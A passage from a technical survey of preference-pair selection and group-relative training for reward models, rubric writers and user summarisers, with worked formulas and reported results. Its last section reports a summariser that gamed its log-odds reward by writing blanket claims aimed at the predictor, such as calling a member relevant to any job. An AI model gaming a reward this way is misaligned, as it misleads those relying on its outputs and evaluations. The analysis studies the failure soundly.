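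Pair difficulty also comes back in, and the amount has a simple formula. Let $y$ be 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second, and let $g$ be the first response's score minus the second's. The derivative of the loss with respect to $g$ is $q-y$, where $q$ is the model's probability for the first response. The fall in the pair's own loss is therefore proportional to $(y-q)^2$, and its average over labels is

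$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-q)^2\big] = (p^*-q)^2+p^*(1-p^*).$$

The term $(p^*-q)^2$ measures the model's error. The term $p^*(1-p^*)$ is the variance of the label, which is largest when people split evenly and doesn't depend on the model.

Now suppose a second person labels the same pair independently, and the developer measures the fall in loss on that new label $y'$. The average becomes $\mathbb{E}[(y-q)(y'-q)]=(p^*-q)^2$, which has no label variance term. The next table applies both formulas to models A and B. It assumes that the two pairs' gaps respond equally strongly to the parameters, and it leaves out that common factor.

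| Model | Pair | Fall on the training label | Fall on a fresh label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 0.048 | 0 |
| A | Close | 0.240 | 0 |
| B | Easy | 0.070 | 0.023 |
| B | Close | 0.250 | 0.010 |

Model A already predicts both probabilities correctly, yet a scheduler rewarded for the fall in loss on the training label would still favor the close pair by a factor of five. It would also choose the close pair for model B, even though B's error is larger on the easy pair. Rewarding the fall in loss on a fresh label gives the right answer for both models.

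For example, if the close pair's label favours the first response and one training step moves A's prediction from 0.60 to 0.62, the loss on that label falls by 0.033, but the expected loss on a fresh label rises by 0.0008 because 0.60 was the correct probability.

Most pairs have only one label, so developers must use other pairs as fresh evidence. They can measure the change in loss on held-out pairs, which RHO-LOSS approximates without a trial update. If developers test every candidate update on the same held-out pairs, the entropy of those pairs cancels when they compare the updates. The choice between absolute and relative change also doesn't matter within a step, because every candidate starts from the same held-out loss.

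### The scheduler SamS

Huang and colleagues built SamS, a scheduler that uses the change in loss during DPO training. They treat choosing pairs as a contextual bandit problem, in which the algorithm receives a description of each option before it chooses. The options are the 64 pairs in a batch, and SamS selects 32 of them for the update. Each pair's description comes from the internal states of the language model being trained, so it changes as training proceeds.

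One network predicts the training reward for each pair. A second network predicts how far off that prediction will be, and SamS adds a multiple of this estimate to the predicted reward so that the scheduler keeps exploring. SamS then selects the 32 pairs with the highest totals.

The training reward has a part for the whole batch and a part for each pair. Huang and colleagues describe the batch part as the reduction in average DPO loss, but their formula exponentiates each loss and then takes a relative change. With $L_{t,i}$ for the loss on pair $i$ of batch $t$ just before the model trains on that batch,

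$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{64}e^{L_{t,i}},\qquad r^{B}=\frac{S_t-S_{t+1}}{\max(S_t,\,S_{t+1})}.$$

Using the loss on batch $t+1$ for the reward has two advantages. On the first pass through the data, the model has not yet trained on that batch, so memorising the chosen pairs does not increase the reward. Training computes this loss anyway, so the reward requires no extra run of the language model. SamS only has to delay the scheduler's update by one step.

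But $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ cover different pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs doesn't cancel. Suppose model B learns nothing between two batches. On average, $e^L$ is 1.44 for the easy pair and 2 for the close pair. If the first batch contains 32 pairs of each kind and the next contains 40 easy and 24 close ones, the reward is 0.041. Real progress in one step is tiny by comparison. One of the datasets has 56,904 pairs, or 889 batches, so if $S$ fell by a quarter over a full pass, the average reward per step would be 0.0003.

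The difficulty of the next batch only adds noise to the reward, since the scheduler doesn't affect which pairs that batch contains. The difficulty of the current batch also adds bias, because the loss of each chosen pair is part of $S_t$. For example, 64 pairs with a loss of 0.69 each give $S_t = 128$. Replacing one with a mislabelled pair whose loss is 2.0 raises $S_t$ to 133.4, and if the next batch is ordinary, the reward rises from 0 to 0.04. Over many batches, the scheduler can learn that high-loss pairs tend to come with high rewards. Any reward that depends on the difficulty of the chosen pair has this bias.

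Exponentiating the loss causes a stranger problem, because it can penalize an improvement in calibration. For a gap $g$ between the first and second response, the expected value of $e^L$ is $1+p^*e^{-g}+(1-p^*)e^{g}$, which is smallest when the gap is half its correct value. On the easy pair, the average is 1.44 for the underconfident model B and 2 for the calibrated model A, so moving from B to A would produce a negative reward. This may rarely matter in the main experiments, where $\beta$ is 0.01. To reach half the correct gap on the easy pair, the first response's log-probability would have to rise by 147 relative to the second's.

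### Margin and uncertainty

The reward for each pair doesn't involve a change in loss. It uses the score gap $g_i$ between the chosen and rejected responses and the log-probability that the language model gives to the chosen response. SamS rescales each quantity so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum 1. Writing $m$ for this rescaling, the pair's reward and the combined reward are

$$r^S_i=m(g_i)+1-m\big(\ln\pi(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)\big),\qquad r_i=\gamma\,\sigma(r^B)+(1-\gamma)\,\sigma(r^S_i),$$

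where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose the gaps run from −0.5 to 1.5 and the log-probabilities from −700 to −100. A pair with a gap of 1.0 and a log-probability of −550 gets 0.75 for its margin and 0.75 for uncertainty, for a total of 1.5. A mislabelled pair with a gap of −0.4 and a log-probability of −250 gets 0.05 and 0.25, for a total of 0.30. The logistic function converts these totals to rewards of 0.82 and 0.57.

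Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difficulty, and look for pairs that are challenging but have a clear preference. They want a large gap so that training avoids ambiguous or wrongly labelled pairs. They also want a low log-probability, because DPO tends to make even the preferred response slightly less likely, especially on difficult examples, and the model may drift towards text unlike anything in the data.

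The margin term still rewards a low preference loss, since the loss falls as the gap rises. The term doesn't decline once the model has learnt a pair, so the scheduler can keep choosing pairs from which the model has little left to learn. The uncertainty term partly counteracts this, but as written it favours long responses, because a log-probability is a sum over tokens.

The two parts also have very different ranges. The logistic function maps a batch reward between −0.04 and 0.04 to a number between 0.49 and 0.51, while the reward for a single pair can range from 0.50 to 0.88. All the chosen pairs in a batch also share the same batch reward. Unless $\gamma$ is close to 1, SamS probably learns much more from margin and uncertainty than from the change in loss.

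### What the SamS experiments support

Huang and colleagues tested SamS on AlpacaEval 2, and the table gives win rates in percent, corrected for length.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO on a random half of each batch | DPO with SamS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.3 | 37.5 | 42.2 |

The headline gain of 5.5 to 8.4 points is over training on the random half, which did worse than ordinary DPO, and the paper's own results for Llama 3 show a gain of only 4.7. Compared with training on all pairs, SamS gained 6.8 points for Mistral and 1.9 for Llama 3. Mistral's win rate without length correction rose more, by 11.3 points (from 24.9 to 36.2), so its answers may also have become longer. The advantage over other methods was smaller when a stronger reward model had labelled the data, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

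Training Llama 3 with SamS took 2.4 hours instead of 2.3 and used about 18 percent less memory, because only half of each batch needs the backward pass that computes gradients. Gao and colleagues' method, which selects the easiest half of the data by held-out loss, gave a similar win rate of 41.7 percent but took at least six hours in total. Using both methods together raised the win rate to 46.5 percent, so SamS seems to provide a benefit that a fixed ranking by difficulty doesn't.

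The scheduler also reduced the damage from wrong labels. After Huang and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the labels in a dialogue dataset, the accuracy of a 2.8-billion-parameter model fell from 64 to 58 percent with ordinary DPO and from 67 to 64 percent with SamS. The margin term alone might explain this, because a mislabelled pair usually has a negative gap.

On the same dataset with its original labels, accuracy was 63 percent when SamS kept a quarter of the pairs in each batch, 67 with half, 68 with three quarters and 64 with all of them. With half the pairs, removing the exploration network lowered accuracy from 67 to 65 percent, so most of the gain over ordinary DPO depended on exploration. None of these tests removes the batch reward, the margin or the uncertainty term. The results are good evidence for the scheduler as a whole, but they don't show that rewarding a fall in loss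 contributed anything.

### Differentiating through training

A more direct method is to calculate how each pair's weight affects the loss on other pairs. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train a reward model with a weight on every pair, then compute how slightly increasing each weight would have changed the loss on a separate target set. They call this derivative a metagradient. They then raise the weights whose increase would lower the target loss, reduce the others to no lower than zero, and repeat.

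For a single gradient step, the metagradient for a pair is $-\eta\,\nabla L_h\cdot\nabla L$, where $L_h$ is now the loss on the target set. This is the negative of the fall in held-out loss derived earlier. Over many steps, the metagradient also includes the pair's later effects, such as making another pair easier to learn. Driss and colleagues typically differentiate through 5 to 10 percent of a training run at a time.

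The experiment used 155,577 votes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, to train a model with half a billion parameters. The target set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, and the test set contained another 6,796. The method reached a test loss of 0.578, about 15 percent lower than unweighted training. Three other methods score pairs by estimated influence and keep only the highest-scoring ones, and the best of these reached 0.619.

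When those selection methods kept only a tenth of the data, their test losses ranged from 1.02 to 1.76, worse than the 0.693 of a model that cannot tell the responses apart. One of the methods, TracIn, had a strong length bias. The shorter response was preferred in 81 percent of the pairs it selected, compared with 40 percent of the full dataset. A signal aimed at held-out loss can therefore still pick up a surface feature such as length, especially if a program uses it to discard most of the data.

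When Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the learned weights on those votes fell during training, and performance recovered in almost every mixture. They also prove that, in a simplified linear model with an ideal selector, a small clean target set is enough to exclude severely wrong labels if there are enough correctly labelled examples.

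The target can also be something other than a loss. In another experiment, they chose weights to improve a reward model's ranking of the language models that had written the responses. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.625, compared with 0.565 when they chose weights to reduce target loss and 0.541 without weights. Training directly on the ranking gave only 0.325, so the ranking was useful for choosing data but not as a replacement for the preference loss.

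### Watching how losses vary together

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimate the effect of a pair without differentiating through training. They sample many slightly different versions of a trained reward model by taking noisy training steps around its parameters. For each version, they record the loss on every training pair and on parts of a benchmark. If versions with a low loss on a pair also tend to have a low benchmark loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

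The measure, susceptibility, is minus the covariance between the benchmark loss and the pair's loss relative to the training average. If three versions have relative losses of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 on a pair, and benchmark losses of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, the covariance is (0.1 × 0.02 + 0 + 0.1 × 0.02)/3 ≈ 0.0013. The susceptibility is then about −0.0013, so more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss.

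In principle, this handles difficulty well. Adding a constant to a pair's loss leaves the covariance unchanged, so a high loss alone doesn't change the pair's weight. On a mislabelled pair, versions that do better on the benchmark will usually have a higher loss. The covariance is then negative and the susceptibility positive, so the pair loses weight.

Wang and colleagues used the method to remove a bias rather than to improve overall accuracy. Their benchmark, RM-Bench, has a "Hard" part in which the worse response is longer or more elaborately formatted, and an "Easy" part in which the better one is. "Hard" doesn't mean that people disagree about which response is better. They chose weights intended to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then retrained a 9-billion-parameter model on 74,508 pairs. Accuracy on the Hard part rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent, and on the Easy part it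 fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed.

As a side effect, accuracy on the Easy part fell by 44.1 points for safety questions that a model ought to answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The average weight of these pairs had dropped to 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights, which the program implements by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 reduced the drop in accuracy to 13.3 points without weakening the improvement on the Hard part.

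Giving each subject area its own target almost removed the safety problem, leaving a drop of 1.7 points. But the drop on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points. Neither benchmark is a fully independent test, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

### Learned weights without a held-out effect

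Some methods learn weights without estimating the effect of training on a pair. In *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network, the meta-learner, to choose between an existing preference pair and a new pair for the same prompt. The language model being trained writes eight responses, and a reward model ranks them to form the new pair.

The meta-learner receives the negative of the DPO loss on the existing pair and returns a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The program generates a new pair with probability $1-w$. It then trains on both pairs, with weight $w$ on the existing one and $1-w$ on the new one. Every eight steps, the program updates the meta-learner on recent training batches, which shifts weight toward whichever pairs, existing or new, had the lower loss.

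This compares the current loss on two different pairs, so their difficulty doesn't cancel out. If the existing pair has a loss of 0.673 because people are almost evenly split on it, and the new pair has a loss of 0.199 because its responses differ obviously, the meta-learner shifts weight to the new pair. Neither loss measures how much the language model would improve by training on that pair.

The method still works well for its intended purpose, reducing the number of new responses that need labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, it used 58 percent as many new labels as a method that generated new pairs for every prompt, and its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was higher, at 43.2 percent against 40.0 percent. Replacing the meta-learner with a fixed formula reduced the win rate to 40.5 percent. Yang and colleagues show that adapting the weights is useful, but their experiments don't separate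 difficulty from quality.

### Noise and cost

Measuring the same held-out pairs before and after an update removes most of the noise that affects SamS. On the close pair, model A's loss differs by 0.405 between the two possible labels. If an update widens the gap by 0.01, the loss changes by about −0.004 under one label and +0.006 under the other, a difference of only 0.01. SamS could get much of this benefit by drawing the next batch early and computing its loss both before and after the update, which would require one more forward pass per step.

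A single update is a poor test of a pair even without this noise. In SamS, each update combines 32 pairs that share one reward, so we can't tell from the reward which pairs helped. Some pairs may also become useful only after further training. Driss and colleagues found that differentiating through one step at a time worked markedly worse than differentiating through longer stretches of training, and they suggest that this may explain some earlier failures of learned weights.

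Longer stretches of training take more compute. On a pool of 77,000 pairs, Driss and colleagues needed 58 GPU-hours before their method gave a better trade-off than the alternatives, even with a very small reward model. Wang and colleagues spent around 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs estimating the susceptibilities, and each new target requires another training run.

Reusing the weights can spread this computation over more models and pairs. Weights from the half-billion-parameter model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Driss and colleagues also trained a linear formula that predicts a weight from a pair's text, so it works on new pairs. The susceptibility weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model. A pair's usefulness therefore seems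 to depend on both the pair and the model.

### Choosing the held-out pairs

The held-out pairs determine what counts as progress. If they contain only mathematics, a correctly labelled and learnable pair about poetry may get a low weight, which would reflect neither the pair's difficulty nor the reward model's quality. As with a comparison model, any bias that the training and held-out labels share will remain. Randomly reversing 10 percent of the held-out labels is also enough to favour model B over model A, and the signal would then reward updates that make a good model less confident.

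Careful labels therefore matter more here than a large number of pairs. Driss and colleagues divided their science and coding pairs between training and the target set in several ways. Using 250 pairs as the target and training on the rest gave a lower test loss at every budget than using them all for either purpose.

The weights can also overfit the target. With a target set of 3,000 difficult, specialised prompts, the first few adjustments improved the test loss, but later ones improved only the target loss. A developer therefore needs further pairs that are not used to choose the weights. Driss and colleagues keep 100 pairs to decide when to stop and a separate test set to measure the result.

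## Comparing several outputs on the same pair

A scheduler chooses its pairs, so a reward that depends on pair difficulty biases what it learns. This bias is easier to avoid for rubric writers, judges that reason before they decide, and writers of user summaries, because they don't choose their pairs. The training program can sample several outputs from one of them on the same pair and compare those outputs, which keeps pair difficulty the same within each comparison.

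The usual way to do this is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics. One step for a summary writer works as follows.

1. The writer produces $G$ summaries for one pair, often four or eight.
2. The reward model predicts the user's choice with each summary, and summary $i$ gets a training reward $r_i$.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$. The result is called the advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/s$.
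4. The program makes each token of a summary more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

The objective also divides each output's contribution by its length, caps the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a token, and penalises drift from the starting model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the full formula in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, a study of summaries of LinkedIn members.

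### What subtracting the mean removes

Suppose a summary's reward is the log-probability of the recorded preference, as in Nam and colleagues' system, and the writer produces four summaries for each of two pairs.

| Pair | Training rewards | Mean | After subtraction | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | −0.9, −0.7, −0.7, −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2, 0, 0, 0.2 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Easy | −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

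The worst summary on the easy pair has a higher raw reward than the best one on the hard pair. Subtracting each group's mean reward centres both groups on zero, so the program compares each summary only with others for the same pair. This baseline isn't independent of the output, because the mean includes the output's own reward. The dependence only multiplies the average update by $1-1/G$, or three quarters for a group of four, and leaves its direction unchanged.

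Subtraction removes the common level of the rewards but not every effect of difficulty. When the score gap $g$ widens slightly, $\ln\sigma(g)$ rises by $1-\sigma(g)$ times as much, so the same increase in the gap raises the reward more where the model gave the recorded preference a low probability. In the table, the best and worst summaries differ in score gap by 0.81 on the hard pair and 1.20 on the easy pair, yet the difference in reward is twice as large on the hard pair. The problem is worse on an easy pair that is mislabelled. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.05, a small change in the gap changes the reward by almost as much, so the incentive to write vaguer summaries is especially strong.

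### When differences are better than absolute values

Subtracting the group mean is the same as comparing each output with every other one and averaging the results, since $r_i-\bar r=\frac1G\sum_j(r_i-r_j)$. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove when such differences help. They study a related problem, in which a model learns to predict numerical ratings of several responses to the same prompt. The true rating of response $a$ to prompt $x$ is

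$$r^*(x,a)=f^*(x,a)+b^*(x),$$

where the model can learn $f^*$ but perhaps not $b^*$, a nuisance that shifts every response to the prompt equally. The pointwise method fits the ratings themselves. The pairwise method fits the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt, so $b^*$ cancels. For GRPO, the pair takes the place of the prompt, the outputs take the place of the responses, and the pair's common level of reward is the nuisance.

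For a finite set of candidate models, the error bounds are, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

$$\text{pointwise: } \varepsilon+\frac{F^2+FR}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \text{pairwise: } \frac{F^2}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2+FR}{N}.$$

Here $N_x$ is the number of prompts, $N$ the total number of ratings, $\sigma^2$ the noise in a rating, $R$ the largest possible rating and $F$ the largest value any candidate model predicts. The term $\varepsilon$ is the best candidate's error on the absolute ratings, and more data doesn't reduce it. This error can come entirely from $b^*$, and the pairwise bound has no $\varepsilon$ term. The pairwise bound also divides $FR$ by the number of ratings instead of the smaller number of prompts.

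Pairwise methods do worse than pointwise ones, which use absolute ratings, when useful comparisons are rare. Lee and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two kinds of response, the rarer of which appears with probability $p$. Two sampled responses differ in kind with probability $2p(1-p)$, so if $p$ is 1 percent, about 98 percent of comparisons give no information about which kind is better. Absolute ratings are informative even when all the responses are of the same kind. In the bounds for linear models, one term grows with the square of a number that measures this problem. For $p=0.01$, the square is about 50 for the pairwise method and 4 for the pointwise one. The term shrinks as $1/N^2$, so it matters mainly in small datasets.

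A larger upper bound doesn't prove that a method does worse, but simulations by Lee and colleagues agree with these bounds. With no nuisance, fitting absolute ratings led to better choices than the pairwise method in all eight simulated problems, at every nonzero rate they tried for the rarer action. When that rate was 2 percent, increasing the nuisance made the pairwise method better. They also trained linear models to choose among a language model's responses, using ratings from three reward models. The pairwise method did clearly better with 64 or more rated responses per prompt. With 512, it reduced the shortfall from the best choice by 10 to 24 percent.

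GRPO groups are much smaller, and the theorem concerns squared error in a fixed dataset, not reinforcement learning. It is still unknown whether the same trade-off holds for the preference loss. But GRPO has the same weakness, because a group contains no useful comparison when every output earns the same reward.

### Rubric writers and their rewards

Rubric writers usually have a simpler reward than summary writers, because the program only checks whether the rubric led to the recorded choice. In Rubric-ARM, the system by Xu and colleagues, the writer sees only the prompt and lists criteria for a good answer. The judge then reads the prompt, both responses and the rubric, explains how the responses do on each criterion, and picks one. With $o$ for the judge's choice and $o^*$ for the recorded one, the rewards are

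$$R_{\text{rubric}}=\mathbf 1[o=o^*],\qquad R_{\text{judge}}=\mathbf 1[o=o^*]+R_{\text{format}},$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The format reward is for addressing every criterion before deciding.

The rubric writer and the judge both start from an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate examples of rubrics and judgements. GRPO then trains the judge with the rubrics fixed, trains the rubric writer with the judge fixed, and repeats. Across ten sets of preference pairs, the system averaged 74.8 percent accuracy, against 70.1 percent for a system that only imitated examples and 58.9 percent for an untrained model given the same two tasks.

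Average accuracy fell to 72.4 percent when the rubric writer was trained first, and to 72.6 percent when the format reward was removed. About three quarters of each drop came from one of the ten sets, a test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9 percent to around 25. The evidence for either choice therefore rests mostly on that set. Xu and colleagues also justify the order with a proof that the rubric writer's gradient is noisier early in training. But the proof analyses an update that uses the raw reward, without GRPO's subtraction, so it is weak evidence of how noisy the actual updates are.

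Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, train a writer of rubrics for long research reports. Each criterion $k$ in a rubric has a weight $w_k$, and a language model rates how well a report meets it, with a rating $v_k$ between 0 and 1. A report's total is the weighted average $\sum_k w_kv_k/\sum_k w_k$. The preference reward $R_{\text{pref}}$ is +1 if the report that people preferred gets the higher total and −1 otherwise, including when the totals tie. The full reward is

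$$R=\lambda_{\text{pref}}R_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_{\text{llm}}R_{\text{llm}}+R_{\text{format}}.$$

A second language model rates the rubric itself, for example from 0 to 4, to produce $R_{\text{llm}}$. $R_{\text{format}}$ is −1 if a program can't parse the rubric. The two constants $\lambda$ set the relative weights.

Lv and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. For each question, they kept only the two best reports, reasoning that a rubric writer learns little from obvious differences. At least three experts compared each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority decided the label. The next table shows how often rubrics from a 30-billion-parameter model ranked held-out reports correctly.

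| Training of the rubric writer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 58.5 |
| Imitation of rubrics by GPT-5 | 59.6 |
| GRPO with the language model's rating of the rubric | 61.5 |
| GRPO with the preference reward | 64.8 |
| GRPO with the full reward | 65.7 |

The preference reward accounted for most of the improvement. The last difference is too small to interpret, because each accuracy has a standard error of 2 points with about 565 test pairs.

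Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4 percent agreement rate between two experts as a practical ceiling on accuracy, and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. That doesn't follow, because the rubric has to match the majority of three experts, which is more predictable than one expert. If every pair were equally hard, this agreement rate would mean that each expert chose the better report 82.7 percent of the time, and a perfect predictor would match the majority on 92 percent of pairs. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, the ceiling would be 71.4 percent. The actual ceiling is somewhere between these two figures, so a better rubric writer could close a gap of between 6 and 26 points.

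### What dividing by the standard deviation puts back

With right-or-wrong rewards of 1 and 0, everything depends on the share $p$ of outputs in the group that succeed. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{success}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Successes in a group of 8 | Success, mean subtracted only | Success, also divided | Failure, also divided |
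|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

In a group of eight outputs scored pass or fail, subtracting the mean reward gives a lone success 1.75 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises this ratio to 2.65. Subtracting the mean removes difficulty from the level of the rewards, but the division brings it back as a weight on the whole pair.

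Division also changes what the component optimizes. Without division, the average update follows the gradient of $p$, so the objective is the average success rate. In a large group, division multiplies that gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Raising the success rate on one pair from 0 to 10 percent then increases that pair's objective by 0.64, while raising it from 45 to 55 percent increases it by 0.20. Without division, each increase would be 0.10.

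The extra weight is useful if rare successes are real discoveries, but with preference labels they are often mistakes. Suppose an easy pair has a wrong label. Seven of eight rubrics are good, so they lead the judge to the better response and get a reward of 0. The eighth misleads the judge into agreeing with the label, and its advantage is 2.65. A hard pair with a correct label gives the same eight rewards and advantages if only one rubric includes the decisive criterion.

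Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct for ambiguity either, since it depends on how much the outputs disagree, not how much people do. If half the rubrics favour response A, the advantages are 1 and −1 whichever label is recorded. When 95 percent of people prefer A, rubrics that favour A get an average advantage of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but when only 60 percent do, they get 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The 60 percent pair provides much less information, but each update from it is just as large.

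Log-probability rewards have a different problem, which is that division can magnify tiny differences. If a user is nearly indifferent and the summaries hardly matter, the four rewards might be −0.694, −0.693, −0.693 and −0.692. Division turns these into −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same values as for both pairs in the first table.

### Dr. GRPO, DARO and the case for dividing

Liu and colleagues (2025) criticised biases of this kind and proposed Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by output length. *DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares Dr. GRPO with other variants by writing each one as GRPO with an extra weight on every problem. For Dr. GRPO, the weight is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of outputs that succeed. This exactly cancels GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The weight is largest when half of the outputs succeed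 and falls to about two thirds of that maximum when 1 in 8 succeed.

Zhou and colleagues object to this weighting too. They argue that it concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, and that a model could forget how to solve easy ones. Their own method, difficulty-aware reweighting policy optimization (DARO), learns a separate weight $w_p$ for every success rate between 0 and 1. With $L_p$ for the loss on problems with success rate $p$, training minimises

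$$\sum_p\left(w_pL_p-\ln w_p\right).$$

For a positive loss $L_p$, the derivative with respect to $w_p$ is zero when $w_p=1/L_p$. A success rate with a loss of 0.05 gets weight 20 and one with a loss of 0.20 gets weight 5, so both contribute equally. The weights keep changing as the model improves.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, like DARO, skips problems on which all outputs succeed or all fail.

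| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO | DARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 39.6 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.4 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 50.8 |

DAPO is the fairest comparison for DARO, which beats it by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The table also gives some support for keeping the division, because GRPO did at least as well as Dr. GRPO on all three models. But those differences are below one point, and another random seed might reverse them.

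Dividing also helps in practice because it makes the advantages independent of the reward's scale, so Rubric-ARM's rewards of 0 and 1 and Lv and colleagues' preference rewards of −1 and +1 produce identical updates. Without division, the −1 and +1 rewards would double every update, and a developer would have to adjust the learning rate.

But results from mathematics may not carry over to preference labels. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem is seldom wrong, so the weight given to a rare success is usually justified. A rubric writer, by contrast, might have 900 correctly labelled easy pairs, on which seven of eight rubrics succeed, and 200 pairs on which only one of eight succeeds, of which 100 are hard but correctly labelled and 100 are mislabelled. Wrong labels would then make up 9 percent of the data but half of those 200 pairs. A method such as DARO, which makes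 each success rate count equally, would give the 200 pairs as much influence as the 900 easy ones.

As a compromise, a variant called Lite PPO divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. This makes the updates independent of the reward's units without giving each pair its own weight. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it did slightly better than GRPO on one model and worse on the other two. It still looks like the safer choice for rubric and summary writers, where some labels are wrong.

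### Groups with no variation

If every output in a group of $G$ gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the component learns nothing from the pair. When each output succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of this is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, it is 0.8 percent at $p=0.5$, 34 percent at $p=1/8$, and 66 percent at $p=0.95$. Training a component that is already good therefore wastes much of the computation.

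*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes the remedy in DAPO, which keeps drawing new prompts until every group in the batch has some variation. This gives a stronger signal per batch but takes considerably longer, because the program generates many outputs that it throws away. Other methods try to predict which prompts will produce variation. McKenzie and colleagues note that the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is highest at a success rate of 50 percent, so a scheduler that selects for variance favours pairs of medium difficulty for the component.

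Filtering out uniform groups does not protect against wrong labels, nor does it make them more common among pairs on which the outputs are equally split. Reversing a label swaps successes and failures, so the amount of variation stays the same. A pair is therefore removed only when all the outputs favour the same response, whether or not its label is correct.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a less obvious problem when rewards are combined. Suppose all eight rubrics for a research question rank the reports correctly, so $R_{\text{pref}}$ is +1 for each of them, and the language model gives one rubric a slightly higher quality rating than the other seven. That rubric's advantage is 2.65 however small the difference in rating. When the preference reward doesn't vary, the auxiliary reward alone determines the advantages, and the division scales them to the usual size. The format reward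 for Rubric-ARM's judge can have the same effect. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward would produce a small advantage.

### Outputs that game the reward

Comparing outputs within a group shows which one earned more but not whether it deserved to. Arora and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to summarise LinkedIn members for a larger, frozen model, which predicted from the summary whether a member would apply for a given job. The labels were therefore job applications and not preferences between two responses. They used Dr. GRPO with four summaries per member and tried two rewards for this task. With $y=1$ if the member applied and 0 if not, and $\hat y$ for the prediction, the rewards were

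$$R_{\text{string}}=\mathbf 1[\hat y=y],\qquad R_{\text{logprob}}=(2y-1)\big(\ln P(\text{yes})-\ln P(\text{no})\big),$$

with the second limited to values between −4 and 6.

Summaries from a model trained on the second reward began to address the predictor. One said the member was "highly relevant to any job description" in three broad categories, and gave a relevance score that it called extremely high. The summaries also focused on recent applications and neglected the rest of the profile. A language model rated them at 84.7 percent for accuracy and 75 percent for conciseness, compared with 89.5 and 94 percent for summaries produced after training on the right-or-wrong reward.

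Arora and colleagues attribute this to the reward for confidence, which favours a few decisive facts over subtler ones. A more specific cause may be that the reward they call a log-probability is, by their formula, the log-odds, which keeps growing as the model becomes more certain. The next table compares the average rewards for a job that a member has a 60 percent chance of applying for.

| Reward | Predictor says 60% | Predictor says 99.75% |
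|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability of the actual outcome | −0.67 | −2.40 |
| Log-odds, limited to −4 and 6 | 0.08 | 2.00 |

The log-odds reward encourages unjustified certainty, which the true log-probability penalizes. The limits on the log-odds reward make this worse. Half of the training examples were applications, so a summary that always led the predictor to a confident yes would get 6 half of the time and −4 the other half, an average of 1, while a summary that left the predictor at even odds would get 0. Nam and colleagues' reward, $\ln\sigma(g)$, has neither problem. Using a preference pair also gives some protection against blanket claims, because a claim that the user likes everything raises the scores of both responses, and these increases largely cancel in the gap.

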